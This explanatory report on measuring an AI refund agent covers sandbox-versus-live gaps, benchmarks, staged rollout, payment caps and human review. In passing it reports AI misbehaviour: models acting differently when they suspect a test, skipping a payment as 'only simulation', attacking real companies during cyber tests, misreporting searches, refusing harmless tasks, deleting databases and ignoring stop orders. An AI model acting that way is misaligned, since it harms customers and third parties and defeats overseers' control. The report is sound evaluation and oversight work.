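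This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers that possibility while working. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that models represent the difference between tests and real use even when no one asks. In all six models examined, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to tell test prompts from real ones. Neither result proves that a model acts on this difference.

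A model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse as well as better. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude never refunded one simulated customer in the vending machine simulation and indicated that it knew the business wasn't real. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If the model would have paid a real customer, the sandbox made it look worse than it is, but it may also have been trying to save the money and used the simulation as an excuse.

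The reverse mistake, treating a real system as a simulated one, does more harm. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

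Anthropic reran the Opus 4.7 incident from key moments with small changes to what the model could see. The model continued to access or attack the company's system in about 69% of unchanged reruns. Showing it further proof that the company was real only lowered the rate to 67%, but a notice that access was forbidden lowered it to 23%, and a firmer instruction from the operator lowered it to zero.

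Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. But its pre-release tests did not reveal the problem, partly because none mixed signs that the setting was simulated with signs that it was real.

The refund agent should have the same instructions and limits in the sandbox as in live operation, with no mention of a test. The shop can then run 200 requests twice, once with obvious signs of a test, such as a customer called Test User, and once with realistic details. If the agent pays noticeably more or fewer refunds in one version, it is reacting to those signs, and the shop should rely on the results from the realistic version.

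Once the agent has handled some live requests, the shop can also use a model to sort the agent's sandbox traces from its live ones, much as Williams and colleagues did with their simulated continuations. The agent should run on the same model in both settings, because Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that the model's writing style affected whether a transcript looked like a test.

### Auditing the refund agent's sandbox

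Suppose the shop's sandbox has a copy of the order database, a mock payment tool, a simulated customer and a reset after every run. The agent gets 95% of test requests right. The shop now changes one thing at a time and measures success again, using only requests that the change affects. If the change affects a share f of live requests and lowers success on them by d, then

extra failures a week = 2,000 × f × d

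The shop can estimate f from its old records, for example by counting how often the carrier and the warehouse disagreed last year. The results might be:

| Change to the sandbox | Live requests affected | Success after the change | Extra failures a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees play the customers | 100% | 88% | 140 |
| Carrier and warehouse records disagree | 4% | 70% | 20 |
| The customer lies about delivery | 2% | 80% | 6 |
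| A payment goes through but reports a timeout | 0.5% | 45% | 5 |
| A colleague refunds the order between steps 6 and 9 | 0.2% | 0% | 4 |

The simulated customer accounts for most of the extra failures, so the shop should read those conversations first. If employees and the simulator each handled 200 requests, the 95% interval for the difference is about 32 to 248 failures a week. That range is too wide for a forecast, but it is enough to identify the simulated customer as the most misleading part of the sandbox.

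The last two rows have the fewest failures, but almost all of those failures are double payments. A payment tool that blocks a second refund for the same item would prevent both kinds, and it is probably the easiest repair in the table.

Together, the changes would cause 175 extra failures a week and lower the success rate from 95% to about 86%. The real number of failures could be lower, because some employees may have lied about delivery without being asked, in which case the table counts those failures twice. It could also be higher, because faults can make each other worse. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents call tools, found that performance under two kinds of disturbance at once can't be inferred from the more damaging one alone. The shop should therefore finish with a test that includes all the changes at their usual rates.

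An audit can cover only the differences someone thinks of. The shop can extend its list by asking the employees who used to handle refunds which cases gave them the most trouble, and by adding each new kind of live failure to the sandbox.

### The case for sandboxes

The sandbox is still useful despite these differences, because tests on a few real customers are hard to repeat. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, points out that content on live websites changes, so an answer that was right when the testers wrote it down may later be wrong. If the refund agent does worse this month than last, the cause could be the new instructions, the carrier's new website or the customers. In a sandbox, the shop can hold the website and the customers fixed and rerun the old instructions.

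A sandbox can also produce rare events on demand without hurting anyone. In the audit above, ten payments a week go through but return a timeout. The shop can run 300 of these cases in the sandbox in a day. Observing 300 in live operation would take 30 weeks, and the shop would get more than half of them wrong, mostly by paying twice.

Sandbox comparisons between agents are fairer too, because both agents can handle the same requests. Suppose a new agent gets 95% of 1,000 requests right and the old one gets 93%. Their results differ on 30 requests, and the new agent is right on 25 of them. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen in about one in 3,000 tests. In a live trial with 1,000 different customers for each agent, a gap of at least two points would arise by chance in about one in 17 trials. The sandbox therefore gives much stronger evidence that the new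 agent handles the sandbox's requests better, but the shop still has to check that it does better with real customers.

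## Comparing sandbox scores with live results

The shop can't look up how far its own agent's score will fall between sandbox tests and live operation. Most published figures for this drop compare different agents doing different work, and the most widely repeated one, a "37% gap", is the difference between two sandbox scores. But the better studies show which kinds of work cause trouble and how a company could measure the drop itself.

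### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison uses the same version of an agent, the same tasks and the same rule for success in both settings. It should also include people doing the tasks in both settings, because live tasks may be harder for people too.

Suppose the refund agent gets 95% of sandbox requests right but only 88% of live ones, while experienced employees get 97% and 91%. The part of the fall that is specific to the agent is

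(95 − 88) − (97 − 91) = 1 percentage point

The other six points of the agent's drop come from whatever also makes live requests harder for employees. The full drop means 140 more failed requests a week than the sandbox score predicted, but giving the work back to employees would prevent only 60 of those failures.

To compare sandbox and live results, a company has to keep the scaffold the same as well as the model. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a collection of benchmark runs, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40.0% of 300 tasks on live websites in one scaffold and 36.7% in another. The ten-task difference could be chance, but the first scaffold cost more than six times as much to run ($1,577 against $246), so a company may test with one and go live with the other.

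The experiment by Zhou, Sun and colleagues comes closest to this standard, because they replaced the simulated customers with people and changed nothing else. But the orders and payments were still simulated, so the experiment measured only the part of the gap that comes from the customers.

### A simulated year and live losses

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the year-long vending machine simulation, the agent searches for suppliers online, orders by email and moves stock from a storeroom to the machine. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent misses this payment for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

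Andon Labs also operates real vending machines and used that experience to make the simulation messier than the first version. The agent now has to cope with dishonest suppliers, refund demands, late deliveries and trusted suppliers that go out of business.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the table with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, plus or minus $1,074. Claude Opus 5 was second with $11,182, $245 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. That gap is too small to rank the two reliably, because their margins were $2,094 and $1,181 respectively.

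Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, quotes an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. Astra earned about a quarter of that, but nobody seems to have tested whether a real person would earn more than Astra.

The simulated profits contrast sharply with the live losses described earlier:

| | Vending-Bench 2 | Make Me a Million-Bench | Andon Market |
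|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at opening |
| Business | One vending machine | Five start-ups | A shop with staff |
| Time | A simulated year | 77 hours | About five months |
| Starting money | $500 | $1,000 each | $100,000 |
| Customers | A sales formula | The public | The public |
| Result | Balance of $15,515 | Average loss of $89 | Balance down by about $40,000 |

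Every row differs, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the move to live operation. Demand may matter most, because a simulated machine has customers from the start, while the live start-ups had to find theirs. An agent in the simulation will make some sales if it stocks popular drinks at a fair price. Time matters too, because 77 hours is less than 1% of a year. After 77 hours, an agent in the simulation would probably also be losing money, since it has to buy stock before it can sell any.

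The tools also differed. Vending-Bench 2 gives agents note-taking and reminder tools designed for the job, while live agents have run into faulty payment cards and websites that blocked them.

The closest live counterpart to the simulation is Project Vend, Anthropic's office shop, where loss-making weeks became rare once the agent had better tools and a newer model. This suggests that an agent can make money from a small shop with customers close by, but Project Vend's customers were mostly Anthropic employees, so the result doesn't show that the simulated sums are realistic.

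Andon Labs could run a proper comparison because it has both the simulation and real vending machines. It could put the same version of an agent in charge of both for the same months, and give a human manager the same budget and email account. An easier first step would be to check the simulation's sales formula against the real machines' records. If a price rise from $2.00 to $2.50 cuts simulated sales by 10% and real sales by 40%, the simulation is rewarding agents for overcharging.

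### Where the 37% gap comes from

*The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test*, a blog post by the outsourcing company Firstsource, puts the gap between lab benchmarks and real deployment at 37%. It calls this the central finding of a framework called CLEAR and says the research drew on production data from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. A post by Manthan gives the figure as 37 percentage points instead and attributes it to "recent industry data".

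*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) proposes CLEAR, which scores agents on cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability. Mehta ran six agents on 300 test tasks and none in live operation. The paper cites the 37% figure from earlier work by AWS, which it credits to the wrong authors.

Mehta also reports that the CLEAR score predicts "production success" much better than accuracy does, with a correlation of 0.83 against 0.41. But 15 specialists judged that success by rating each agent's readiness for deployment from test results, and nobody deployed the agents to check the ratings.

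*Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration*, an AWS paper by Shu, Das and colleagues (2024), compares a single agent with a team of specialised agents under a supervisor. Both ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and were tested on 30 scenarios in each of three fields.

| Field | Single agent | Team of agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Mortgages | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
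| Software development | 53% | 90% | 37 points |

Language models played the users, generated the tools' results and judged the outcomes. The 37-percentage-point figure is therefore the largest of three differences between two designs in a sandbox, and amounts to 11 of 30 software scenarios. Shu and colleagues call it "an absolute regression of up to 37%", which may explain why it has been repeated as a percentage with a different meaning.

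Anyone using this figure for planning would get very different forecasts depending on its unit. An agent that scores 50% in the sandbox would fall to 13% if it lost 37 points, but to about 32% if it lost 37% of its score. No evidence supports either forecast. A particular agent's true gap could be smaller or larger, and this figure can't be used to predict which.

### Agents on live websites

Web agents offer better evidence because researchers can test them on real sites. In *WebCanvas* (2024), agents that did well in static offline tests did not always do well on live websites. Later studies report large drops in performance, but some of these have little to do with the move to live sites.

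In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave six agents the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. OpenAI's Operator completed 61% and four of the others about 30%, although companies had reported scores close to 90% on an earlier benchmark, WebVoyager. Both benchmarks use live websites, so the difference in scores is not a gap between sandbox and live operation.

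WebVoyager's tasks were easier than the new benchmark's. A crude agent that searched Google and opened one of the results solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager's tasks, compared with 22% of a sample from the new benchmark. WebVoyager's automatic grader was also too lenient, partly because it accepted answers that agents had made up. The study is good evidence that an easy test can produce a high score in any setting.

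Agents have since caught up on these tasks. By July 2026, the best Online-Mind2Web score listed by Steel.dev, which collects results for web agents, was 97.0%. The original study used human reviewers, and this score may come from a different grader.

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on harder work. Its 153 tasks on 144 live sites require the agent to change something, such as placing an order, booking an appointment or applying for a job. A browser extension lets the agent use the real site but blocks the final request, so no order goes through. Another model then compares the agent's blocked request and trace with those of a person who did the same task.

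Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest of the eight models, at 33.3%. Qwen 3.5 scored 26.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 6.5%. There were 68 tasks that no model solved, although a person had completed each one. The judging model's verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 93% of Sonnet's runs and 85% of GPT-5.4's, so grading errors can't explain scores this low.

The traces show that some runs failed because sites blocked the agents as bots or because agents refused harmless tasks on safety grounds. Six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation page but failed to submit. Failed runs were usually longer than successful ones. Sonnet made a median of 120 tool calls when it failed and 64 when it succeeded. Its failed runs were often longer because it kept retrying on a site that had blocked it.

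Zhang and colleagues point out that the same models score far higher on sandbox benchmarks. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes about 75% of the tasks in Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL*, which uses simulated copies of websites. The newer Sonnet 4.6 scores 41 points lower than that on ClawBench, which suggests that agents do worse on live sites, but the tasks and the grading also differ. To measure the gap directly, someone would have to copy a few of ClawBench's sites and run the same agent on the same tasks in the copies.

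The best listed scores on the two live benchmarks, 97.0% and 33.3%, are even further apart. They come from different agents, and perhaps no one had submitted newer models to ClawBench by July. Still, agents can evidently do well on live websites. They seem to struggle when they have to fill in long forms, get past bot checks and commit to a final step.

The refund agent pays through the shop's own tool, so bot checks are a minor problem for it. Stopping before the last step could be a serious problem, so the shop should count the runs in which the agent decides to pay and works out the amount but never issues the payment.

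### Real commissions without a client

The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. On average, a project cost about $630 and took a person 29 hours. Reviewers compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and count it as a success if it is at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, in its announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported 41.3% for that model at high effort and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. A 2025 measurement of the gap may therefore be a poor guide to an agent that a company buys today.

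The index's briefs and files resemble those in live work, and it has a human baseline, which most tests lack. That baseline is demanding, because even a second freelancer of equal skill wouldn't always match the first. The second freelancer would score 50% if reviewers never called a tie.

The original client has already accepted the freelancer's work and is no longer involved, so the agent can't ask what the brief means, and nobody sends back a draft, changes the deadline or refuses to pay. The agent also can't harm anyone's live systems. A score of 41.3% therefore measures how often the agent can produce good work from a fixed brief. A company would still have to find out how the agent deals with clients.

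### Trials with random assignment

Random assignment can separate the effect of an agent from everything else that changes in a business. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used it in a market for employees' belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and gave each an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then bargained with each other for a week without asking their owners for approval.

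Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants learned which one at the end. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants handed over the goods.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which is a lot when the median price was $12. Yet participants rated both models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. A split this uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

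A weaker agent may cost the refund shop's customers money without getting lower ratings from them, so the shop has to check the refund amounts itself.

Project Deal's two all-Opus markets, one real and one not, offer only a limited comparison of sandbox and live results. They were alike until the bargaining was over, so any difference between their deals would mostly be luck. The real market added only the exchange of goods, in which one man received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The participants were also volunteers from a single company, with little reason to cheat each other.

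Few published trials seem to have randomly assigned a firm's ordinary work to an agent, but at least one reports a clear success. In *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to a human interviewer, a voice agent or a choice between the two. Interviews by the agent led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more staying for at least 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted that the agent would do worse.

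The agent had a narrow task, and human recruiters still made every hiring decision. The trial shows that an agent can outperform people at one step of a process, but not how it would do if it also chose whom to hire. Because the trial compared the agent with people, it doesn't measure the gap between sandbox and live results.

### Incident lists without denominators

A list of incidents counts failures but not the runs that went well. Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute logged 19 unsanctioned actions by AI in 2026. In one of them, a coding agent deleted a production database and all its backups in nine seconds. To turn the 19 into a failure rate, we would need to know three other quantities:

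reported incidents = runs × failure rate × share noticed × share of those reported

If the 19 listed failures came from a million runs and the list included every failure, the failure rate would be 19 per million. If they came from ten million runs and the list included only 1% of failures, the rate would be 190 per million. The count would double if companies used agents twice as much and the failure rate stayed the same.

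Incident lists are still useful for finding out what can go wrong. One deleted database is enough reason for a company to check whether its own agent can delete backups. But comparing two products by their number of incidents will usually favour the one with fewer users.

### What surveys and resolution rates count

Surveys usually measure the share of firms that have had a problem with an agent, while the shop needs to know the share of runs that go wrong. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) describes a Harris Poll of 685 chief information officers in eight countries, paid for by the AI software company Dataiku. In the UK, 53% had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers. The average across all eight countries was 31%.

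A firm counts once whether its agent broke policy in one run or in thousands. If each firm makes n runs and each run has a chance r of a serious breach, the share of firms that see at least one is

1 − (1 − r)^n

At the refund shop's 104,000 runs a year, a breach rate of one in 138,000 runs would produce the UK survey's 53%. At 1,000 runs a year, the rate would have to be about one in 1,300. The same survey result therefore fits agents whose failure rates differ by a factor of about 100.

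The difference between the UK and the average is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the eight countries had equal samples, about 86 people answered in the UK, and the margin of error on the 53% is about 11 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But British firms may use more agents, or watch them more closely, and firms that read their agents' traces will find breaches that others miss.

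The wording of the question also matters. A month after the Dataiku survey, *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (Kelly, 2026) reported that figure from ServiceNow, another software company. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by the research firm EMA. Mills reports that three in four businesses had some kind of AI failure in the past year. These figures are compatible because a policy breach that hurts customers is a much narrower event than a security incident or an AI failure. Companies that sell software for managing AI also have a reason to ask questions that produce high numbers.

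Vendors of customer-service agents have the opposite incentive when they advertise a resolution rate, usually the share of cases that the agent closes without a person. Suppose the refund agent closes 1,700 of the week's 2,000 requests alone, so the vendor can report 85%. If 80 of those customers got a wrong decision and another 120 gave up, the agent handled only 1,500 requests properly, or 75%. If the vendor also leaves out 200 requests that the agent immediately passed to a person, the advertised rate rises to 94%.

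Before comparing such a rate with a sandbox score, the shop should ask which requests the vendor counted, who decided that a case was resolved, and whether customers came back. It could then apply its own ledger check to a random sample of the closed cases.

### When live results beat the sandbox

An agent can do better in live operation than in its tests, often because the company gives it easier work. On Online-Mind2Web, Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56% of all tasks but 90% of the easy ones, which took a person five steps or fewer. A company that tested the agent on all the tasks and then used it only for easy ones could see a large improvement without any change in the agent. For a fair comparison, the company would have to recalculate the sandbox score for the easy tasks alone.

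Human help can also raise the live result. If an employee corrects most of the refund agent's mistakes, customers get better outcomes, but the agent itself is no more reliable, and its mistakes will reach customers if the shop removes the employee. The records should therefore keep the agent's original decision as well as the corrected one.

Sometimes the live agent has better information. A real customer can send a photo or explain a vague request, while a simulated one may have nothing to add to its script. Test tasks also go out of date. Xue and colleagues found that 47% of the 650 tasks they checked from an older web benchmark were invalid or had outdated answers. An agent could fail many of those tasks and still work well on the current website.

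Published live results also tend to come from agents that companies kept. If a shop tries three agents on real requests and drops the two that do badly, its later live figures describe only the third. That agent's live score may well be higher than the average sandbox score of all three, even if each agent did worse with real customers than in the sandbox.

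## Moving an agent into live operation in stages

The shop can't learn from published figures how well its agent will handle real customers, so it has to find out for itself while little is at stake. It can do this in five stages. First, the agent works through past cases. Second, it decides live cases without carrying out its decisions (shadow running). Third, it handles a small share of live cases, with a person approving each payment. Fourth, it handles the same share without approval. Fifth, it takes on more of the work. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that look after computer systems, recommends a similar order and argues that an agent should gain authority based on how it has used the authority it already has, rather than on its model's capability.

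### What failures cost

Suppose the shop has improved its refund agent until it gets 98% of requests right, and an ordinary failure costs $40. The weekly loss is

2,000 × 0.02 × $40 = $1,600

Suppose also that one request in 5,000 ends in a severe failure that costs $20,000. For example, a business customer returns one $40 lamp from a $20,000 order, and the agent refunds the whole order. The shop would have one such failure every two and a half weeks on average, which adds $8,000 to the average weekly loss. Severe failures are 100 times rarer than ordinary ones but account for five-sixths of the total loss.

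An accuracy score barely reflects the cost of severe failures. Halving them would save $4,000 a week but raise accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, while halving the ordinary failures would save $800 a week and raise accuracy from 98% to 99%.

Severe failures are also hard to rule out. By the rule of three, 3,000 cases without one are still compatible with a rate of one in 1,000, which would cost $40,000 a week. Ruling out a rate above one in 5,000 takes about 15,000 cases without a severe failure, or seven and a half weeks of the shop's requests. If the true rate is one in 5,000, the agent will cause an average of three severe failures in that time, costing $60,000, and has only a 5% chance of causing none. The shop should therefore gather as much of this evidence as it can before the payments are real, and limit what a severe failure can cost.

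### Conditions for moving on and moving back

The shop might set these conditions:

| Stage | Amount of work | Move on if | Move back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 3,000 past requests | At most 75 wrong, none severe | A severe failure occurs |
| Shadow running | All requests for 7.5 weeks | Agent wrong no more often than employees, no severe failure | The agent lacks records or tools it needs |
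| Small share with approval | 100 requests a week for 4 weeks | Reviewers correct at most 14 decisions and catch 16 of 20 planted errors | The agent proposes a severe error, or reviewers miss most planted errors |
| Same share without approval | 100 requests a week for 4 weeks | At most 14 wrong, none severe | Six wrong in one week, or one severe |
| Expansion | 10%, 25%, 50%, then all, for 4 weeks each | Failure rate stays the same | Failure rate doubles, or one severe failure |

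A team should write down its stopping criteria before the rollout starts, because after months of work on an agent it will be tempted to explain away a bad week. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) likewise recommends limited releases with stopping criteria set in advance.

### Replay of past cases

Replay is good at showing whether a new version is better or worse than the old one. Williams and colleagues tested its forecasts against OpenAI's live traffic. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the live results, and they made similar predictions retrospectively for earlier releases. When a misbehaviour's live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts cover only forbidden content, such as sexual material.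 In those categories, replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests.

Replay was less accurate at predicting how often a behavior would occur. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the live system, which suggests that better engineering could reduce them.

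With recent conversations, the forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. If the shop's replay were equally accurate, a 2% forecast could mean 23 to 70 failures a week.

Nubank also found that offline tests can predict which version will do better. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven versions of the bank's card-delivery agent. The versions that failed less often in tests on real or simulated conversations got higher customer ratings, though these ratings measure satisfaction, not whether the agent was right. Part of the improvement came from giving later versions more tools, since the starting version could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person. The team also used the tests to drop unpromising versions.

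Replaying ordinary traffic will miss most rare failures, but the shop can replay more of the cases where such failures are likely. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of weighted sampling as a future improvement. Suppose severe failures happen only with orders over $1,000, which account for 2% of requests, or 40 a week. About 17 months of records would contain 3,000 of them. If the agent handled all 3,000 without a severe failure, the upper bound on its severe failure rate would be one in 1,000 for large orders, and therefore one in 50,000 for all requests. The weakness of this method is that it assumes small orders are safe.

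### Shadow running

In shadow running, the agent receives live requests and reads live records, but the scaffold blocks every payment and message. This exposes the agent to conditions that replay can miss, such as new products or a slow carrier website. In experiments on software upgrades for robots and similar agents, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found that sandbox tests caught 60% of the detected faults and shadow running caught the other 40%. Unstable retries showed up only in shadow running because they depended on live timing. The split could be quite different for a refund agent.

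Shadow running can also uncover work that nobody has written down. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for smaller companies, lists missing data, needless escalations and employees' hidden corrections among the things shadow running reveals. For instance, an employee may routinely phone the carrier before refusing a claim, but the agent can't find the carrier's answer in the order database.

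Employees make mistakes too, so their decisions can't be treated as the correct answers when judging the agent. Suppose the agent and the employees disagree on 200 of the first 4,000 requests. A third person reviews these cases without knowing who made which decision, and finds the agent wrong in 80, the employee wrong in 70 and both decisions acceptable in 50. The agent's known failure rate is then 2%, about the same as the employees'. The shop should also check a sample of the cases where they agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

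The agent also has to work from the records as they stood before the employee acted. If the employee pays the refund first, the agent will find it in the ledger at step 6 and refuse the request.

Shadow running is the cheapest way to collect the 15,000 cases. A short program can compare each proposed payment with the price of the returned items, so nobody has to read every trace. A $20,000 mistake loses no money because the payment is never made. But the agent doesn't receive customers' answers to its questions or encounter payments that time out.

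### A small share of live cases

The shop next gives the agent 5% of requests, or 100 a week. It should choose them at random, because employees who pick the cases themselves will probably give the agent the easy ones. Even if nobody caught any errors, the expected loss would be 5% of $9,600, or $480 a week. Nubank starts new versions at 1% to 5% of traffic, which is plenty of conversations for a bank with more than 100 million customers, but 1% at the shop would be only 20 requests a week.

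In the approval stage, the agent talks to the customer and prepares the refund, and a person decides whether to release the money. The shop learns how real customers respond to the agent and how often reviewers change its decisions, but not how much harm the agent would do without this review.

Once the agent acts without approval, the shop can see the results of the agent's own decisions, such as rejected transfers, complaints and repeat claims. An employee should still read all 100 cases the next day, which takes a little over three hours. Moving the agent back a stage after six wrong decisions in a week rarely results in a false alarm. An agent with a 2% failure rate would trigger this rule in about one week in 65, while one whose failure rate had risen to 8% would have an 82% chance of triggering it in the first week.

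Neither small trial reveals much about severe failures, because 400 clean cases leave an upper bound of about one in 130.

### Expansion

Giving the agent a larger share of requests can reveal problems that depend on scale. The agent may reach the carrier's limit on lookups, or fraudsters may discover which story it accepts and repeat it. Mistakes with a common cause also affect more customers. If someone publishes the wrong return policy, an agent handling 5% of requests applies it to 100 customers a week, compared with 2,000 if it handles all of them.

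By the end of four weeks at 50%, the agent will have handled 7,200 requests without approval. It would need to handle 15,000 for live evidence alone to rule out a severe failure rate above one in 5,000. The shop will therefore have to rely on the shadow results and strict limits when it gives the agent all the work.

### Limits in software and in instructions

A software limit makes an action impossible even if the agent ignores its instructions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming and did not stop when she told it to.

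Software limits are also much easier to test than instructions. To check a $500 payment limit, the shop can have the sandbox agent request $501 and confirm that the payment tool refuses. A few such tests can show more about this limit than thousands of runs can show about an instruction, because ordinary code treats every request for $501 alike. The shop should repeat the test on the live configuration. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft framework for banks, warns that a control can exist in the documents but be missing from the running system.

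*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone can undo them. The software first blocks forbidden actions, then allows safe ones, and sends whatever is left to a person. For refunds, the rules might be:

- Block any payment above the price of the returned items, and any second refund for the same item.
- Allow refunds of up to $500 to the original card if the customer has made no other recent claim.
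- Ask a person about everything else, which comes to 200 requests a week.

The rule against paying more than the price of the returned items would stop the $20,000 lamp refund if the record of returned items is correct. The $500 cap also protects against severe failures nobody has thought of. If the agent can lose at most $500 per incident, the same rate of 0.4 incidents a week costs $200 a week instead of $8,000. The cap works only if the shop also limits the total for each customer, address and hour, because forty payments of $500 add up to $20,000.

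The shop can make some actions reversible by delaying them. If the payment tool holds each refund for a day, the nightly checks can cancel a duplicate before the money leaves. However, every customer waits a day longer for a refund.

Required checks, which helped in Project Vend, should be built into the tools as well. At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues combine lookups that are always used together into one tool, so the model can't call them in the wrong order. They also make every action safe to repeat, since a model may try again after an unclear result. The shop's payment tool could automatically search the ledger before every payment.

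Too many fixed steps can make an agent rigid. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the ride-hailing company Lyft sends fraud and safety cases to people but doesn't prescribe every step of the agent's work. Lorica advises limiting what an agent may do rather than how it reasons. The refund agent could then choose its own steps for investigating an odd delivery but would be unable to pay more than $500.

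*The Integrator Advantage* lists autonomous payment, along with dismissing employees, among the uses that smaller companies should avoid. That is good advice for a shop whose payment system has no caps. But a blanket ban seems too strict, because the risk is much smaller with a hard cap and payments only to the original card.

### What human approval saves

Suppose the shop has no caps yet, and the riskiest 200 requests account for 90% of the severe losses and 20% of the ordinary ones. Losses from those requests make up $7,520 of the $9,600 expected weekly loss. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors saves $6,016. At two minutes a request and $30 an hour, the reviews cost $200.

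| Requests reviewed | Errors caught | Saved per week | Cost of review | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 200 | 80% | $6,016 | $200 | $5,816 |
| All 2,000 | 80% | $7,680 | $2,000 | $5,680 |
| All 2,000 | 50% | $4,800 | $2,000 | $2,800 |

Reviewing everything is slightly worse even if reviewers stay alert, and much worse if the extra work makes them careless. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model of reviewers who tire, though it did not test real people. Once the caps are in place, approval saves much less because the possible losses are smaller.

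### Fatigue, overtrust and delay

The 80% catch rate may be optimistic. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Hyrax, a site for software developers, reports that in an Anthropic test, people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. That share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

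At a catch rate of 13.6%, reviewing the riskiest 200 requests would save about $1,020 a week instead of $6,016. However, commands are harder to judge than refunds. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was making automated review the default.

In Yan's experiment, automated review had no clear advantage. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately let through about 40% of those seven, while an automated reviewer let through about 46%. A third group, who set standing rules in advance, let through the most, about 60%. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they usually said yes.

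What reviewers see also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these cases, users had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed a command without making its effect clear; some cases involved both. The shop's approval screen should therefore show "$20,000 refund for one $40 lamp" rather than the text of a tool call.

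Asking people for approval less often may help too. Hyrax reports that users who approve nearly every command reject 39% of the agent's plans. A reviewer at the shop should make one decision per refund, with the evidence on one screen, instead of approving each of the ten steps.

Even a reviewer who isn't tired can trust the agent too much. After seeing it get 49 requests right, a reviewer reasonably expects the 50th to be right and checks it less closely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors to see whether reviewers still catch them. If they catch only 10 of 20, their review is stopping about half of the mistakes. The software must block payment on the planted cases. The paper also recommends that reviewers not benefit from what they approve, so the shop shouldn't pay them by the number of cases they close.

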